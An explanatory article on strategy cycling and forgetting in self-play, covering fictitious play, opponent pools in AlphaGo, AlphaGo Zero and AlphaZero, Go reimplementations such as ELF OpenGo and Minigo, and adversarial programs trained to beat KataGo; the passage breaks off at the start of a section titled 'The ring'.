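# Strategy cycling, forgetting and league training in AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and AlphaZero

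## How self-play can go round in circles

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against itself. When the program wins, it receives a reward and adjusts itself to make the choices that led to the win more likely. Since the opponent is the same program, it improves at the same pace. IBM researchers trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon this way in 1992. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), about the company's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, lists better-known successors: AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi, and OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2.

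A known defect of self-play is that a program may drop a strategy for one that beats it, later drop that one too, and eventually return to the first no stronger than before. Engineers can guard against this by choosing which opponents the program meets in training. AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and AlphaZero used quite different methods for choosing these opponents.

A *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that picks a player's actions from what the player observes. Training keeps changing the network's parameters, and a *checkpoint* is a saved copy whose parameters no longer change. "Self-play" alone means games against the current version only, while "self-play with a pool" also includes games against past checkpoints. The games are *zero-sum*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero.

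### When "better" means something

In some games, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so all players can be ranked from worst to best. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls such games transitive. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind paper, uses a stricter definition, in which every player v has a rating f(v) and the result of v against w is f(v) − f(w). Under that definition, the choice of training opponent doesn't change the goal. Swapping one opponent for another shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, so the candidate with the highest rating does best against any opponent.

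The Elo system, familiar from chess, adds an S-shaped curve that turns the difference in ratings into a probability of winning:

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

The constant α only sets the scale. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 600 points about 97%. The curve also explains much of self-play's appeal. It is nearly flat when the learner is far ahead of a weak opponent, so getting better hardly changes the win rate and the learner has little to learn from. When the learner plays a copy of itself, it is always at the steep middle of the curve, where getting better changes the win rate most.

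In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. A rating f that put each move above the one it beats would need f(rock) > f(scissors) > f(paper) > f(rock), which is impossible. A game or a set of players with this property is *non-transitive*. If one player always throws rock, another always throws scissors, and a third always throws paper, each wins one match and loses one in a round robin. Elo therefore gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest in every pairing, although the winner of each is certain.

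A cycle can look like progress on an Elo chart. Suppose each of the three players has an expected score of 76%, instead of 100%, against the player it beats, and a learner moves from the rock-like policy to the paper-like one, then to the scissors-like one, then back to rock. If each version is rated only by its match against its predecessor, the rating rises by 200 points at every step. After three steps the learner is back at its starting policy, with a rating 600 points higher. The Elo formula would then give that policy an expected score of 97% against itself, when the true value is 50%.

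### Rock, paper, scissors, rock

In the simplest form of self-play, the learner repeatedly replaces its policy with the *best response* to the current one, meaning the policy that scores highest against it. In rock-paper-scissors, if version 1 always plays rock, version 2 always plays paper, version 3 scissors, version 4 rock again, and the cycle repeats forever. Each version always beats the one before it, loses to the one two steps back, and draws with the one three steps back, which is identical to it. After 300 updates, the learner has completed the cycle 100 times and is back to playing rock, even though every update passed the only test in use, beating the previous version.

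Self-play can go in circles even when the player changes in small steps, as real networks do. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the disc game, a smooth variant of rock-paper-scissors. A player is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc, and its score against (w₁, w₂) is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The small change that most improves a player against an exact copy of itself is a step in the direction (v₂, −v₁), which is at right angles to the line from the center to the player. The player therefore circles the center and never gets closer to it, even though the center is the only point that no opponent can beat.

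The sensible policy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move at random a third of the time. Every reply to that mixture scores 0 on average, so if both players use it, neither can gain by changing alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a *Nash equilibrium*, and every finite two-player zero-sum game has at least one, provided that players may randomize. A policy's *exploitability* is the amount that a worst-case opponent can win against it on average. The even mixture has an exploitability of 0, while always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, since paper beats it every time. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper wins half the games and loses a quarter of them.

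That zero guarantees only that the even mixture won't lose on average. The mixture also scores 0 on average against an opponent who always throws rock, even though switching to paper would win every round.

### Fictitious play

The oldest remedy for cycling is *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, each player responds to the average of the opponent's moves so far, instead of to the latest move. Two identical learners that start with the same move and break ties the same way have the same history, so one set of counts describes both. In the table, both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The last column gives the total that each move would have scored against all the moves so far, and both players throw the move with the highest total next.

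| Round | Throw | Counts so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Totals against those counts (rock, paper, scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, +1, −1 |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, +1, 0 |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, +1, +1 |
| 4 | paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, +1, +2 |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, +2 |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, +2 |
| 7 | scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, +2 |
| 8 | scissors | 1, 3, 4 | +1, −3, +2 |
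| 9 | scissors | 1, 3, 5 | +2, −4, +2 |
| 10 | rock | 2, 3, 5 | +2, −3, +1 |

The learner throws rock once, paper three times and scissors five times, then rock seven times, paper nine times and scissors eleven times. The runs grow because a lead built up over many rounds takes many rounds to undo. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact counts of rock, paper and scissors after 9k² rounds as 3k² − 2k, 3k² and 3k² + 2k, for any whole number k. The ninth row of the table is the case k = 1. The counts are 8, 12 and 16 after 36 rounds, and 280, 300 and 320 after 900, or 31.1%, 33.3% and 35.6%. The frequencies keep approaching a third each, and the exploitability of the average falls from 0.22 after nine rounds to 0.11 after 36 and 0.02 after 900.

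The latest response, meanwhile, is as easy to exploit as ever. After round 900 the learner throws rock 61 times in a row, and an opponent who knew the rule would throw paper and win all 61 games. *Approximating the Solution*, a game theory text from UCLA, includes a version of this as an exercise. One player follows fictitious play, and a second player who knows this can hold the first to a payoff of zero in every round, even though an equilibrium strategy would guarantee the first player about 0.59.

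Only the average strategy converges, and nobody plays it in any one round. To use it, an engineer has to keep the old responses and choose among them at random, or train another policy to imitate the mixture. A designer who trains against a pool of past versions but deploys only the newest network is using something closer to the latest response, for which the classical theorem gives no guarantee. A different family of methods, which reached top-level play in the board game Stratego, changes the learning rule so that the latest policy itself converges.

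Julia Robinson proved the theorem in the same year, 1951. It holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, whatever the rule for breaking ties. However, Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, points out that Robinson's result concerns the *set* of equilibria. When a game has many equilibria, the average approaches the set but may keep moving within it, and in some games it must. Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, so this problem doesn't arise. The guarantee no longer holds outside zero-sum games. Lloyd Shapley constructed a two-player game with three strategies each in which fictitious play never converges, as Daskalakis and Pan (2014) recall in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*.

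Fictitious play can also converge slowly. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always does at least this well. Daskalakis and Pan refuted the conjecture for the case where an adversary breaks ties. Wang refuted it without any ties after the first round, using a ten-move game in which halving exploitability takes eight times as many rounds. In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that there is no limit to how slow the polynomial rate can be. Starting from rock-paper-scissors, they build a game for each whole number k from 2 upward, with (k + 1)² − 5 moves, in which exploitability shrinks like t^(−1/k). When k is 8, the game has 76 moves and halving exploitability takes 256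 times as many rounds.

These matrices were purpose-built, and nobody has shown that StarCraft or Go resembles them. Still, they are a reason not to rely heavily on the unqualified claim that fictitious play converges. The theorem also assumes exact best responses and equal weight on every past round. A network that learns by trial and error finds only approximate best responses, and a pool of checkpoints contains only a sample of its past versions.

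### Cycles in the game, cycling in training, forgetting in the network

DeepMind calls forgetting the most salient drawback of self-play. It says an agent may keep improving against itself yet forget how to beat an earlier version, which can leave it "chasing its tail", and gives rock-paper-scissors as an example. This explanation mixes a fact about the game with one about the training process and one about the network, though any of these can be true without the others.

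A cycle in a game is a property of its payoffs, and it doesn't necessarily make training cycle. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three, rock, paper and scissors would still form a cycle, but a learner that found the fourth move would keep playing it, because the best response to that move is the move itself. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, warns that in this kind of game, a program that plays only against its most recent version might cycle through the three strategies forever and never find the one that beats them all.

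*Strategy cycling* is training that returns to strategies it had left, without lasting progress. Usually a cycle in the game causes it, but it can also happen without one. In Moon's example, one player has two moves and every payoff is zero, so the game contains no cycle and there is no skill to forget. Under a particular rule for breaking ties, fictitious play still brings the share of the second move to one half after 4, 8 and 16 rounds and to two thirds after 6, 12 and 24, and it swings between those values forever.

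*Forgetting* is losing the ability to beat an opponent or strategy that the policy could once beat. For example, a chess network might learn to checkmate with bishop and knight, then train for weeks against opponents who never let the game reach that ending. The updates that improve its openings could overwrite the technique, so that an old checkpoint could now get a draw by steering the game into that ending. This is forgetting without cycling, because there is no ring of strategies that beat one another and training hasn't returned to an earlier point.

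Rock-paper-scissors is a poor illustration of forgetting. A learner that moves from paper to scissors loses its win over rock, but better memory could not have prevented this, because both sides move at once and no single throw beats both rock and scissors. StarCraft is more mixed. When DeepMind (2019) first announced AlphaStar that January, it compared the game to rock-paper-scissors because neither has a single best strategy. But a StarCraft player can also scout what the opponent is building and choose a suitable reply, so one policy could contain counters to different strategies. If it has lost one, either the network overwrote it or training stopped requiring it, and practice against old checkpoints is the obvious remedy. When players must choose without seeing what the opponent has chosen, the same practice can at best teach a good mixture of strategies.

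### The hall of fame

Researchers encountered all of this in the 1990s, in a field called competitive coevolution. They bred populations of programs by selection, measuring each program's fitness by its results against other programs that were also evolving. Nolfi and Pagliuca (2024) treat competitive coevolution and self-play as the same method.

Choosing opponents was already a design problem then, partly because of the number of matches required. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, a paper on evolving programs that chase each other, Reynolds listed the rules in use for pairing opponents. For a population of 100, having everyone play everyone takes 4,950 matches per generation, a knockout tournament takes 99, and pairing newcomers with each other takes 50. Karl Sims, who evolved simulated creatures, had each newcomer play the previous champion, which takes 100 matches.

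Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, explain the weakness of Sims's rule. The champion changes every generation, so the direction of selection changes too, and a long run of improvements over the previous champion may produce no overall progress. Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, proposed a remedy called the "hall of fame", in which the experimenter saves the champion of every generation and tests each new candidate against a random sample of them. They tested it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. An opponent pool of past checkpoints works in essentially the same way.

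Miconi and Channon report a drawback that Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano found when they tested a hall of fame, a pool of past opponents, on simulated predators and prey. Individuals that evolved with a hall of fame were clearly better at beating their own ancestors, but in the more complex settings they lost more often than they won against individuals that evolved without one. The suggested reason is that as the hall fills up, selection depends increasingly on opponents that no longer change, so candidates end up fitted to the history of one particular run. This result comes from one experimental setting and doesn't show that pools are harmful in general. It led Miconi and Channon to distinguish between improvement over predecessors against current opponents (local progress), against ancestral opponents (historical progress), and against everything the game allows (global progress). A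 pool favors historical progress, but designers want global progress, which a program's record against its own past can't establish.

### Improvement against whom?

Balduzzi and colleagues framed the difficulty as a question of what the training objective should be. In a non-transitive game, they write, the aim is for agents to get stronger, "but against whom is unclear".

A theorem states that any symmetric zero-sum game between players such as neural networks splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the cyclic part, every player's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. Self-play relies on the transitive part, where a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. In a purely cyclic game, all players are equally good on average, so one player can be better than another only against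 a particular set of opponents. Whoever picks the opponents therefore also picks the objective, even if the written reward is only for winning.

Researchers usually describe the choice of opponent as an *opponent distribution*, the probabilities with which a learner meets each possible opponent at a given point in training. Zhang and colleagues organize their survey of self-play around a table of these distributions, with one row per learner. In plain self-play the learner always meets the latest version, while in fictitious play it meets all past versions with equal probability. Another rule computes a Nash equilibrium among the stored players and trains the new player against that mixture, which serves as a substitute for the single best player that the game lacks. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a variant, the rectified Nash response, in which each player in the equilibrium trains only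 against the members of that mixture that it already beats or ties.

Rock-paper-scissors also illustrates the argument for having players ignore their weaknesses. If rock trains against paper, which beats it, it becomes more like scissors, and if paper trains against scissors, it becomes more like rock. All three players drift toward the middle, and the population as a whole can do less than before. AlphaStar's rule for drawing past opponents, prioritized fictitious self-play, instead favors opponents that the learner does badly against, but its purpose was to produce one robust player rather than a varied population.

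A single player's strength means little in a cyclic game, so the paper scores whole populations. When two populations face each other, each side picks its best mixture of members, and the score is the expected result. The paper defines a population's *gamescape* as the full range of results its mixtures can produce, and proves that enlarging the gamescape never worsens the population's score against any other population. Training therefore aims to enlarge the gamescape.

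The experiments used two games about dividing resources. In one, Colonel Blotto, each player divides 10 coins among three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Every method got the same number of calls to the learning routine. Rectified Nash did best, followed by the even spread and the plain Nash mixture, which did about equally well, and self-play did worst.

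Self-play finished last when only its final player competed against whole populations. When the researchers kept every version it had produced, self-play slightly outperformed both the even spread and the plain Nash mixture in Blotto. It still came last in the other game, a continuous relative of Blotto called differentiable Lotto, though by a smaller margin. In Blotto, at least, much of self-play's deficit seems to have come from discarding the old versions.

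A larger gamescape also does not guarantee that a population is less exploitable. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) gives a counterexample based on rock-paper-scissors, in which one player also has an upgraded version of each move. In this game, adding the policy that enlarges the gamescape is not the best way to reduce the population's exploitability. The best policy to add may therefore depend on whether the designer wants more variety or better protection against a worst-case opponent.

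## How AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero chose their opponents

In 2016 and 2017, DeepMind published three programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo trained against a pool of its past versions. AlphaGo Zero learned from games that its best version so far played against itself. AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), used only its newest version. Training against past versions is the usual guard against cycling, but the programs got much stronger as DeepMind dropped it, so either these games don't need that guard or another part of the training served the same purpose.

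### From a pool to a single network

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. A copy of that network then improved by playing against a pool of its earlier versions. In each round, the current network played 128 games against one version picked at random from the pool. After a win, the learning rule made all the current network's moves in that game more likely, and after a loss, it made them less likely. Every 500 rounds, a copy of the current network joined the pool. Training lasted 10,000 rounds, or 1.28 million games, so the pool grew to about 20 copies.

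According to the paper, the pool stabilizes training by "preventing overfitting to the current policy". A network that plays only one opponent can learn tricks that work only against that opponent. The paper has no comparison run without the pool, so it doesn't show how much the pool helped. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from. Playing without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program.

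The pool affected the finished program only indirectly. AlphaGo chose its moves with a search that used the network trained to imitate humans, because this worked better than using the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because humans consider a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one. The self-play network supplied data for a *value network*, which predicts the winner from a position. In each of some 30 million games, the human-imitating network played the first part, the program inserted one random move for variety, and the self-play network then finished the game against itself.

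AlphaGo Zero used neither human games nor the pool. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that started from random parameters and learned to predict both good moves and the winner. The best version so far played both sides of every training game. Training produced a new checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and each checkpoint played 400 games against the current best. If it won more than 55% of them, it became the new best and began generating the training games.

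The margin was meant "to avoid selecting on noise alone", and it does this well. A checkpoint exactly as strong as the current best would win 200 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so it would pass only about 2% of the time. The test also stops a network that has suddenly become worse from filling the training data with bad games. But it does not prevent cycles, because in the rock-paper-scissors example where each version beats its predecessor 76% of the time, every version would pass, including the one that brings the learner back to its starting point. Karl Sims paired newcomers with the champion in much the same way in the 1990s, and his method had the same weakness.

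AlphaZero dropped the test as well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues write in their 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, that the program maintains one network, updates it continually and generates games with its latest parameters. The version published in *Science* a year later, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, adds the word "always". This is plain self-play, which cycles in rock-paper-scissors.

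| | AlphaGo, self-play stage | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players in training games | Current network against a random earlier version | Best version so far against itself | Newest version against itself |
| Test for a new version | None | More than 55% of 400 games against the best so far | None |
| Search in training games | None | 1,600 simulations per move | 800 simulations per move |
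| Starting point | Network trained on human games | Random | Random |

AlphaZero dropped the test without visible harm. In the *Science* article, it won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for the same number of steps. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the test, because AlphaZero learned from twice as many positions per step and only AlphaGo Zero exploited the symmetry of the Go board. The change from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero is even harder to interpret. AlphaGo Zero dropped the opponent pool and added search to the training games at the same time, so its success can't show that a pool was unnecessary without search.

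### How search produces the training targets

In its self-play stage, AlphaGo learned from who won each game. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also learned from who won, but they learned which moves to choose from the output of a *Monte Carlo tree search*, run for each move in a training game. The search explores possible continuations from the current position, concentrating on the promising ones.

1. The network looks at the position and gives every legal move a prior probability P. It also gives the position a value v, its estimate of the result.
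2. The search runs a simulation, a walk down the tree of possible continuations. At each position on the way it takes the move with the highest Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n). Q is the average value found after that move so far, n is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, N is the number for all moves together, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried.
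3. When the walk reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it. The search adds this value to the averages of all the moves that led there, and starts the next simulation.
4. After the last simulation, the search turns the visit counts at the starting position into probabilities π, and the program picks its move from these.
5. At the end of the game, the program stores each position with its π and the final result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

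Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p get closer to π and its value v gets closer to z. It minimizes (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters.

Suppose the network gives three moves prior probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and 1,600 simulations visit them 320, 1,200 and 80 times. The new training target is each move's share of the visits, which is 20%, 75% and 5%. The network learns to prefer the second move before any search, so the next search starts from a better guess.

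AlphaGo Zero was much stronger with search than without it. In a tournament among DeepMind's programs, the fully trained version had a rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone, playing the move it gave the highest probability, had 3,055. Silver and colleagues credit the search inside the training loop with "precise and stable learning", the closest they come to explaining why the program needed no pool of opponents.

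Tree search provides a plausible mechanism for that claim. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so the replies that work best for the opponent get the most visits. Each move is therefore tested against a range of replies, not just the one the newest network is most likely to play. Suppose a move sets a trap that the current network always falls into. AlphaGo's learning rule would keep rewarding the trap until an opponent from the pool happened to avoid it. A tree search can find the refutation during the same game, and the training target then moves away from the trap.

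This protection is limited by the network that guides the search. A refutation with a very low prior probability may get few visits, and those won't help if the network also misjudges the position that follows. People later beat strong Go programs by steering them into positions of this kind.

### What is proved and what is conjecture

A theorem gives one reason to expect less cycling in Go and chess than in rock-paper-scissors. Go and chess are games of *perfect information*, in which players take turns and see everything that has happened. Every position in such a game has a definite value under perfect play. This value can be found by starting at the final positions, where the rules determine the result, and working backward, always giving the player to move the best available outcome. A player who always chooses a move that achieves this value is guaranteed at least that result against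 any opponent without randomizing, which no strategy in rock-paper-scissors can do.

The theorem guarantees that an optimal strategy exists, but not that training will reach it, and it doesn't determine how imperfect players do against each other. Three chess players who usually draw could still form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors if the first knows an opening trap that catches the second, the second knows one that catches the third, and the third knows one that catches the first. This could happen even though chess has an optimal strategy that none of them could beat. Irpan's warning about self-play that never escapes such a cycle therefore applies here too.

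A second theorem, noted in the AlphaGo paper, is that standard forms of Monte Carlo tree search converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations goes to infinity. The paper estimates that Go has about 250 legal moves per position and that a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10^360 possible sequences. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move and relied on a learned value for positions in the middle of the game, so the theorem gives little assurance about what any one search will find. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training loop as approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, but they don't prove that it converges.

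The other candidate explanations are conjectures too. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the most recent 500,000 games, and the AlphaZero preprint uses AlphaGo Zero's settings unless it specifies others. The network therefore learned from the search results of many recent versions, which should smooth out sudden changes of style. This *replay window* resembles the averaging in fictitious play, but it is short. It held about a tenth of the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day first run and less than 2% of the 29 million in its 40-day second run. It also differs from an opponent pool, because an old version's games stay in the data for a while but the old version never plays against the new one to exploit its mistakes.

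Rock-paper-scissors shows that a window can slow a cycle without ending it. A learner that always plays the best response to its last 100 throws, with a fixed rule for ties, must eventually repeat a sequence of 100 throws, because there are finitely many of them. From then on, its play repeats. It can't settle on a single throw, because the best response to 100 rocks in a row is paper. The comparison with AlphaZero is loose, since AlphaZero's network imitates the contents of its window and doesn't play a best response to them. But the example shows that averaging over recent play isn't guaranteed to end a cycle.

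Exploration noise might also help by bringing back strategies that the program has stopped using. At the start of each search, AlphaGo Zero mixed its network's move probabilities with random ones, in a ratio of three to one. For the first 30 moves of a game, it also chose moves with probabilities proportional to how often the search had visited them. After that, it chose the most visited move. According to Silver and colleagues, the noise ensures that the program may try any move, while the search can still overrule bad ones. This works best for ideas that succeed after one unusual move. If a forgotten strategy needs five unusual moves in the same game, and noise produces each with a probability of 1%, the full sequence would occur about once in 10 billion games, compared with the 21 million games of Go that AlphaZero played in training, according to its preprint.

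To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to remove each factor in turn and measure cycling after each change. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) removes one of them, search during training. It presents QZero, which learns Go from scratch by self-play. QZero stores past games and learns from them repeatedly, and its learning rule rewards some randomness in the choice of moves. Self-play can therefore learn Go without search in the training loop, but this result doesn't show how much the stored games or the added randomness contributes.

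### What DeepMind reported

Silver and colleagues address cycling and forgetting in one sentence of the AlphaGo Zero paper, where they write that learning progressed smoothly and did not suffer from the "oscillations or catastrophic forgetting" suggested in earlier literature. The accompanying evidence is a chart of Elo ratings over training time, which they computed from games that successive versions of the program played against each other and against some older programs.

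A cycle may not show on an Elo chart, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. DeepMind must have had more informative data, because the ratings came from games between versions, but the paper doesn't give each version's win rates against all earlier ones. It also doesn't describe any attempt to train an opponent to beat the finished program, which would have given a lower bound on its exploitability. The AlphaZero preprint and the main *Science* article include neither the win rates nor such an attempt. The sentence about oscillations thus means that the researchers saw none on the chart they published. Two years later, DeepMind warned in its AlphaStar paper that self-play of this type may chase cycles.

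The AlphaGo Zero paper includes AlphaGo's matches against the human professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its rating calculation, because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

DeepMind published data on which openings and sequences the programs favored during training. For AlphaGo Zero, it tracked *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board. After 10 hours the program favored a weak corner move. After 47 hours its most frequent sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which human professionals also play, and later it switched to a new variation. For chess, Silver and colleagues took the 12 openings that appear more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games, and plotted how the share of AlphaZero's training games using each one changed over time. They report that AlphaZero discovered all 12 on its own and played them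 frequently during training. In shogi, according to the *Science* article, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other.

An opening's popularity curve can't show whether a program is cycling. An opening may decline because the program has found its flaw, and it may return because the program has found a better way to play it, which would be progress. Identifying a cycle would require knowing whether the later version still beats the earlier ones that played the opening.

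The matches from these openings are more informative about forgetting. Silver and colleagues had the finished AlphaZero play 100 games from each of the 12 openings against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. Over all 1,200 games it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. Its worst result was in one line of the Sicilian Defence, where it lost seven of its 50 games as Black and won three. So the final program could still play all of these openings well, however their popularity had changed during training. However, Stockfish doesn't look for AlphaZero's particular weaknesses, and AlphaZero's full search could have made up for anything its network had forgotten.

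The *Science* article also reports that independent training runs reached similar performance. This suggests the method is reliable, though similar ratings don't rule out a cycle.

### What the reimplementations found

DeepMind didn't release these programs, so other groups rebuilt them and recorded much more about what went wrong than DeepMind did. The most systematic record is *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), from Facebook AI Research. Their program followed AlphaZero's rule of always using the newest network and trained on 20 million games. An early version won all 20 games it played against four top professionals.

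Tian and colleagues found that their networks' strength varied widely when measured against other models. Lowering the learning rate, which makes each update smaller, didn't remove this variation. They chose their final network through matches between versions, and the best one came from about 86% of the way through training rather than the end.

They also tested how far a self-play rating can mislead. Their self-play Elo compares each saved network only with the one before it, and comparing networks every 25,000 training steps gave a higher final rating than comparing them every 50,000. If Elo described the networks perfectly, the spacing wouldn't matter, because the rating gains over two short intervals would add up to the gain over one long interval. Some of the difference may come from noise in the measured win rates, but cycles like rock-paper-scissors would inflate the rating in the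 same way.

As an alternative they used *Nash averaging*. They played a tournament among all the networks saved at intervals of 50,000 steps, about 30 in total, and rated each one against a Nash equilibrium mixture of them all. This rating revealed losses of skill that the self-play Elo missed, particularly between steps 300,000 and 400,000. A single ranking can't capture both a network's win over its predecessor and its worse result against the mixture. These losses are the most direct evidence of non-transitive results in AlphaZero-style training of Go. The decline was temporary, and the program went on to reach superhuman strength. The results don't show that training returned to an earlier strategy, as it would in a true cycle.

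Minigo, another open reimplementation, also used new networks to generate games without testing them first. Its log of training runs, *Results*, reports that performance in the fifth run improved dramatically after a cut in the learning rate and then reverted almost completely. The team suspected poorly shuffled data, a badly chosen learning rate or too few new games per network. Any of these engineering faults could explain the reversal without a cycle among strategies. In the tenth run, which used 22 million games, the strength of successive networks varied widely, and the swings seemed to grow as training continued. AlphaGo Zero's 55% test would have kept the weaker of these networks from generating games.

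The log also has evidence that ratings from a narrow group of opponents can be misleading. On a public server for Go programs, Minigo played many variants of Leela Zero, a crowd-sourced reimplementation, and their similar styles distorted its rating. Its results depended heavily on whether an opponent could exploit its weakness in *ladders*, long chases that can run across the whole board. In a later run, the team matched networks that had similar ratings but came from very different stages of training, and found that they played very differently.

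Minigo's openings changed during training, as AlphaGo Zero's did. In the tenth run, the program switched from one favorite corner sequence to another, and by the end it was opening on different points of the board as Black. In the second run, almost every version favored the same opening move. The team wondered whether early programming errors had made the network favor that move so strongly that exploration noise couldn't change it. If so, such noise does little to bring back strategies that a program has stopped considering.

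Despite these problems, ten days of training on 800 of Google's specialized chips eventually produced a version of Minigo that played evenly against Leela Zero, according to the paper *Minigo*. Leela Zero's progress is less useful as evidence about pure self-play. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, reports that Leela Zero also trained at various points on data from stronger ELF OpenGo networks.

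The clearest case of forgetting in these records came from resigning games early and had nothing to do with old opponents. Go programs resign lost games to save computing time, so their training data contain fewer endgames. The Minigo team made its program play a fraction of its games to the end because otherwise, the team wrote in its log, "we forget how to play endgame". The team raised that fraction from 5% to 20%, then concluded that so many decided positions had probably hurt the network's judgment, and settled on 10%. ELF OpenGo had a related problem when its network overestimated White's chances. Black then resigned too early, the stored games became less varied, and the error could have reinforced itself if the system hadn't sampled equal numbers of wins for each color. AlphaGo Zero also played 10% of its games to the end, to check that it wasn't resigning games it could have won,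 and this may have preserved its endgame skill without help from past opponents.

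## What attacks on KataGo revealed about AlphaZero-style training

Minigo's endgame play suffered because its training games seldom reached the endgame. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, had a similar weakness in a kind of position that hardly ever arises between good players, and nobody seems to have exploited it for about three years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the weakness by training a second program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023).

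*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* describes how David Wu, KataGo's creator, kept AlphaZero's method but added many improvements so that learning took less computation. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero after the equivalent of 513 days of training on one V100, a data-center chip. The networks that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days. In Go Magic's March 2026 interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that the name refers to *kata*, the martial arts forms that people practice alone, because the program plays only against itself.

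Volunteers have supplied the computing power for KataGo's training since November 2020 and have contributed more than 106 million training games, according to KataGo's website. The maintainers rate each network by playing it against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". They say the ratings may still be slightly inflated because only KataGo networks take part.

### Training an opponent to beat one program

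Nobody can compute the exploitability of a Go program exactly, because that would require finding the best reply in each of Go's roughly 10^172 possible positions. But any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on its exploitability. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) turned this into a method by freezing a policy and using search and reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to it. In small games, where the exact value is known, their estimates converged to it.

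Wang and colleagues then tried the method on a replica of AlphaZero. They report that the trained opponent won 90% of its games when the replica played without search, and 65% when it used 800 simulations per move, as AlphaZero did in training. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 65% win rate is an average score of 0.30, so the replica's exploitability was at least about 0.30. They estimate that with 800 simulations the replica was at least as strong as a top-200 professional, but they can't say for certain that it was superhuman.

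Their own attack on KataGo left no such doubt. They call the attacking program the *adversary* and the frozen copy of KataGo the *victim*. The adversary started from random parameters. Unlike a program in self-play, it learned only from its own moves, because learning from the victim's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. Its tree search predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's network, rather than with its own as in self-play. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its parameters.

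An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so the researchers first trained it against an early KataGo checkpoint without search. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a later checkpoint, and eventually to the newest network with more and more search. KataGo's public archive of old networks made this possible.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against the newest KataGo network playing without search. It exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the rules KataGo trained under count every stone left on the board as alive. KataGo passed while a few hopeless enemy stones still stood in its territory, so it lost the points for that territory. The researchers then added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all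 1,000 of its next games.

### The ring

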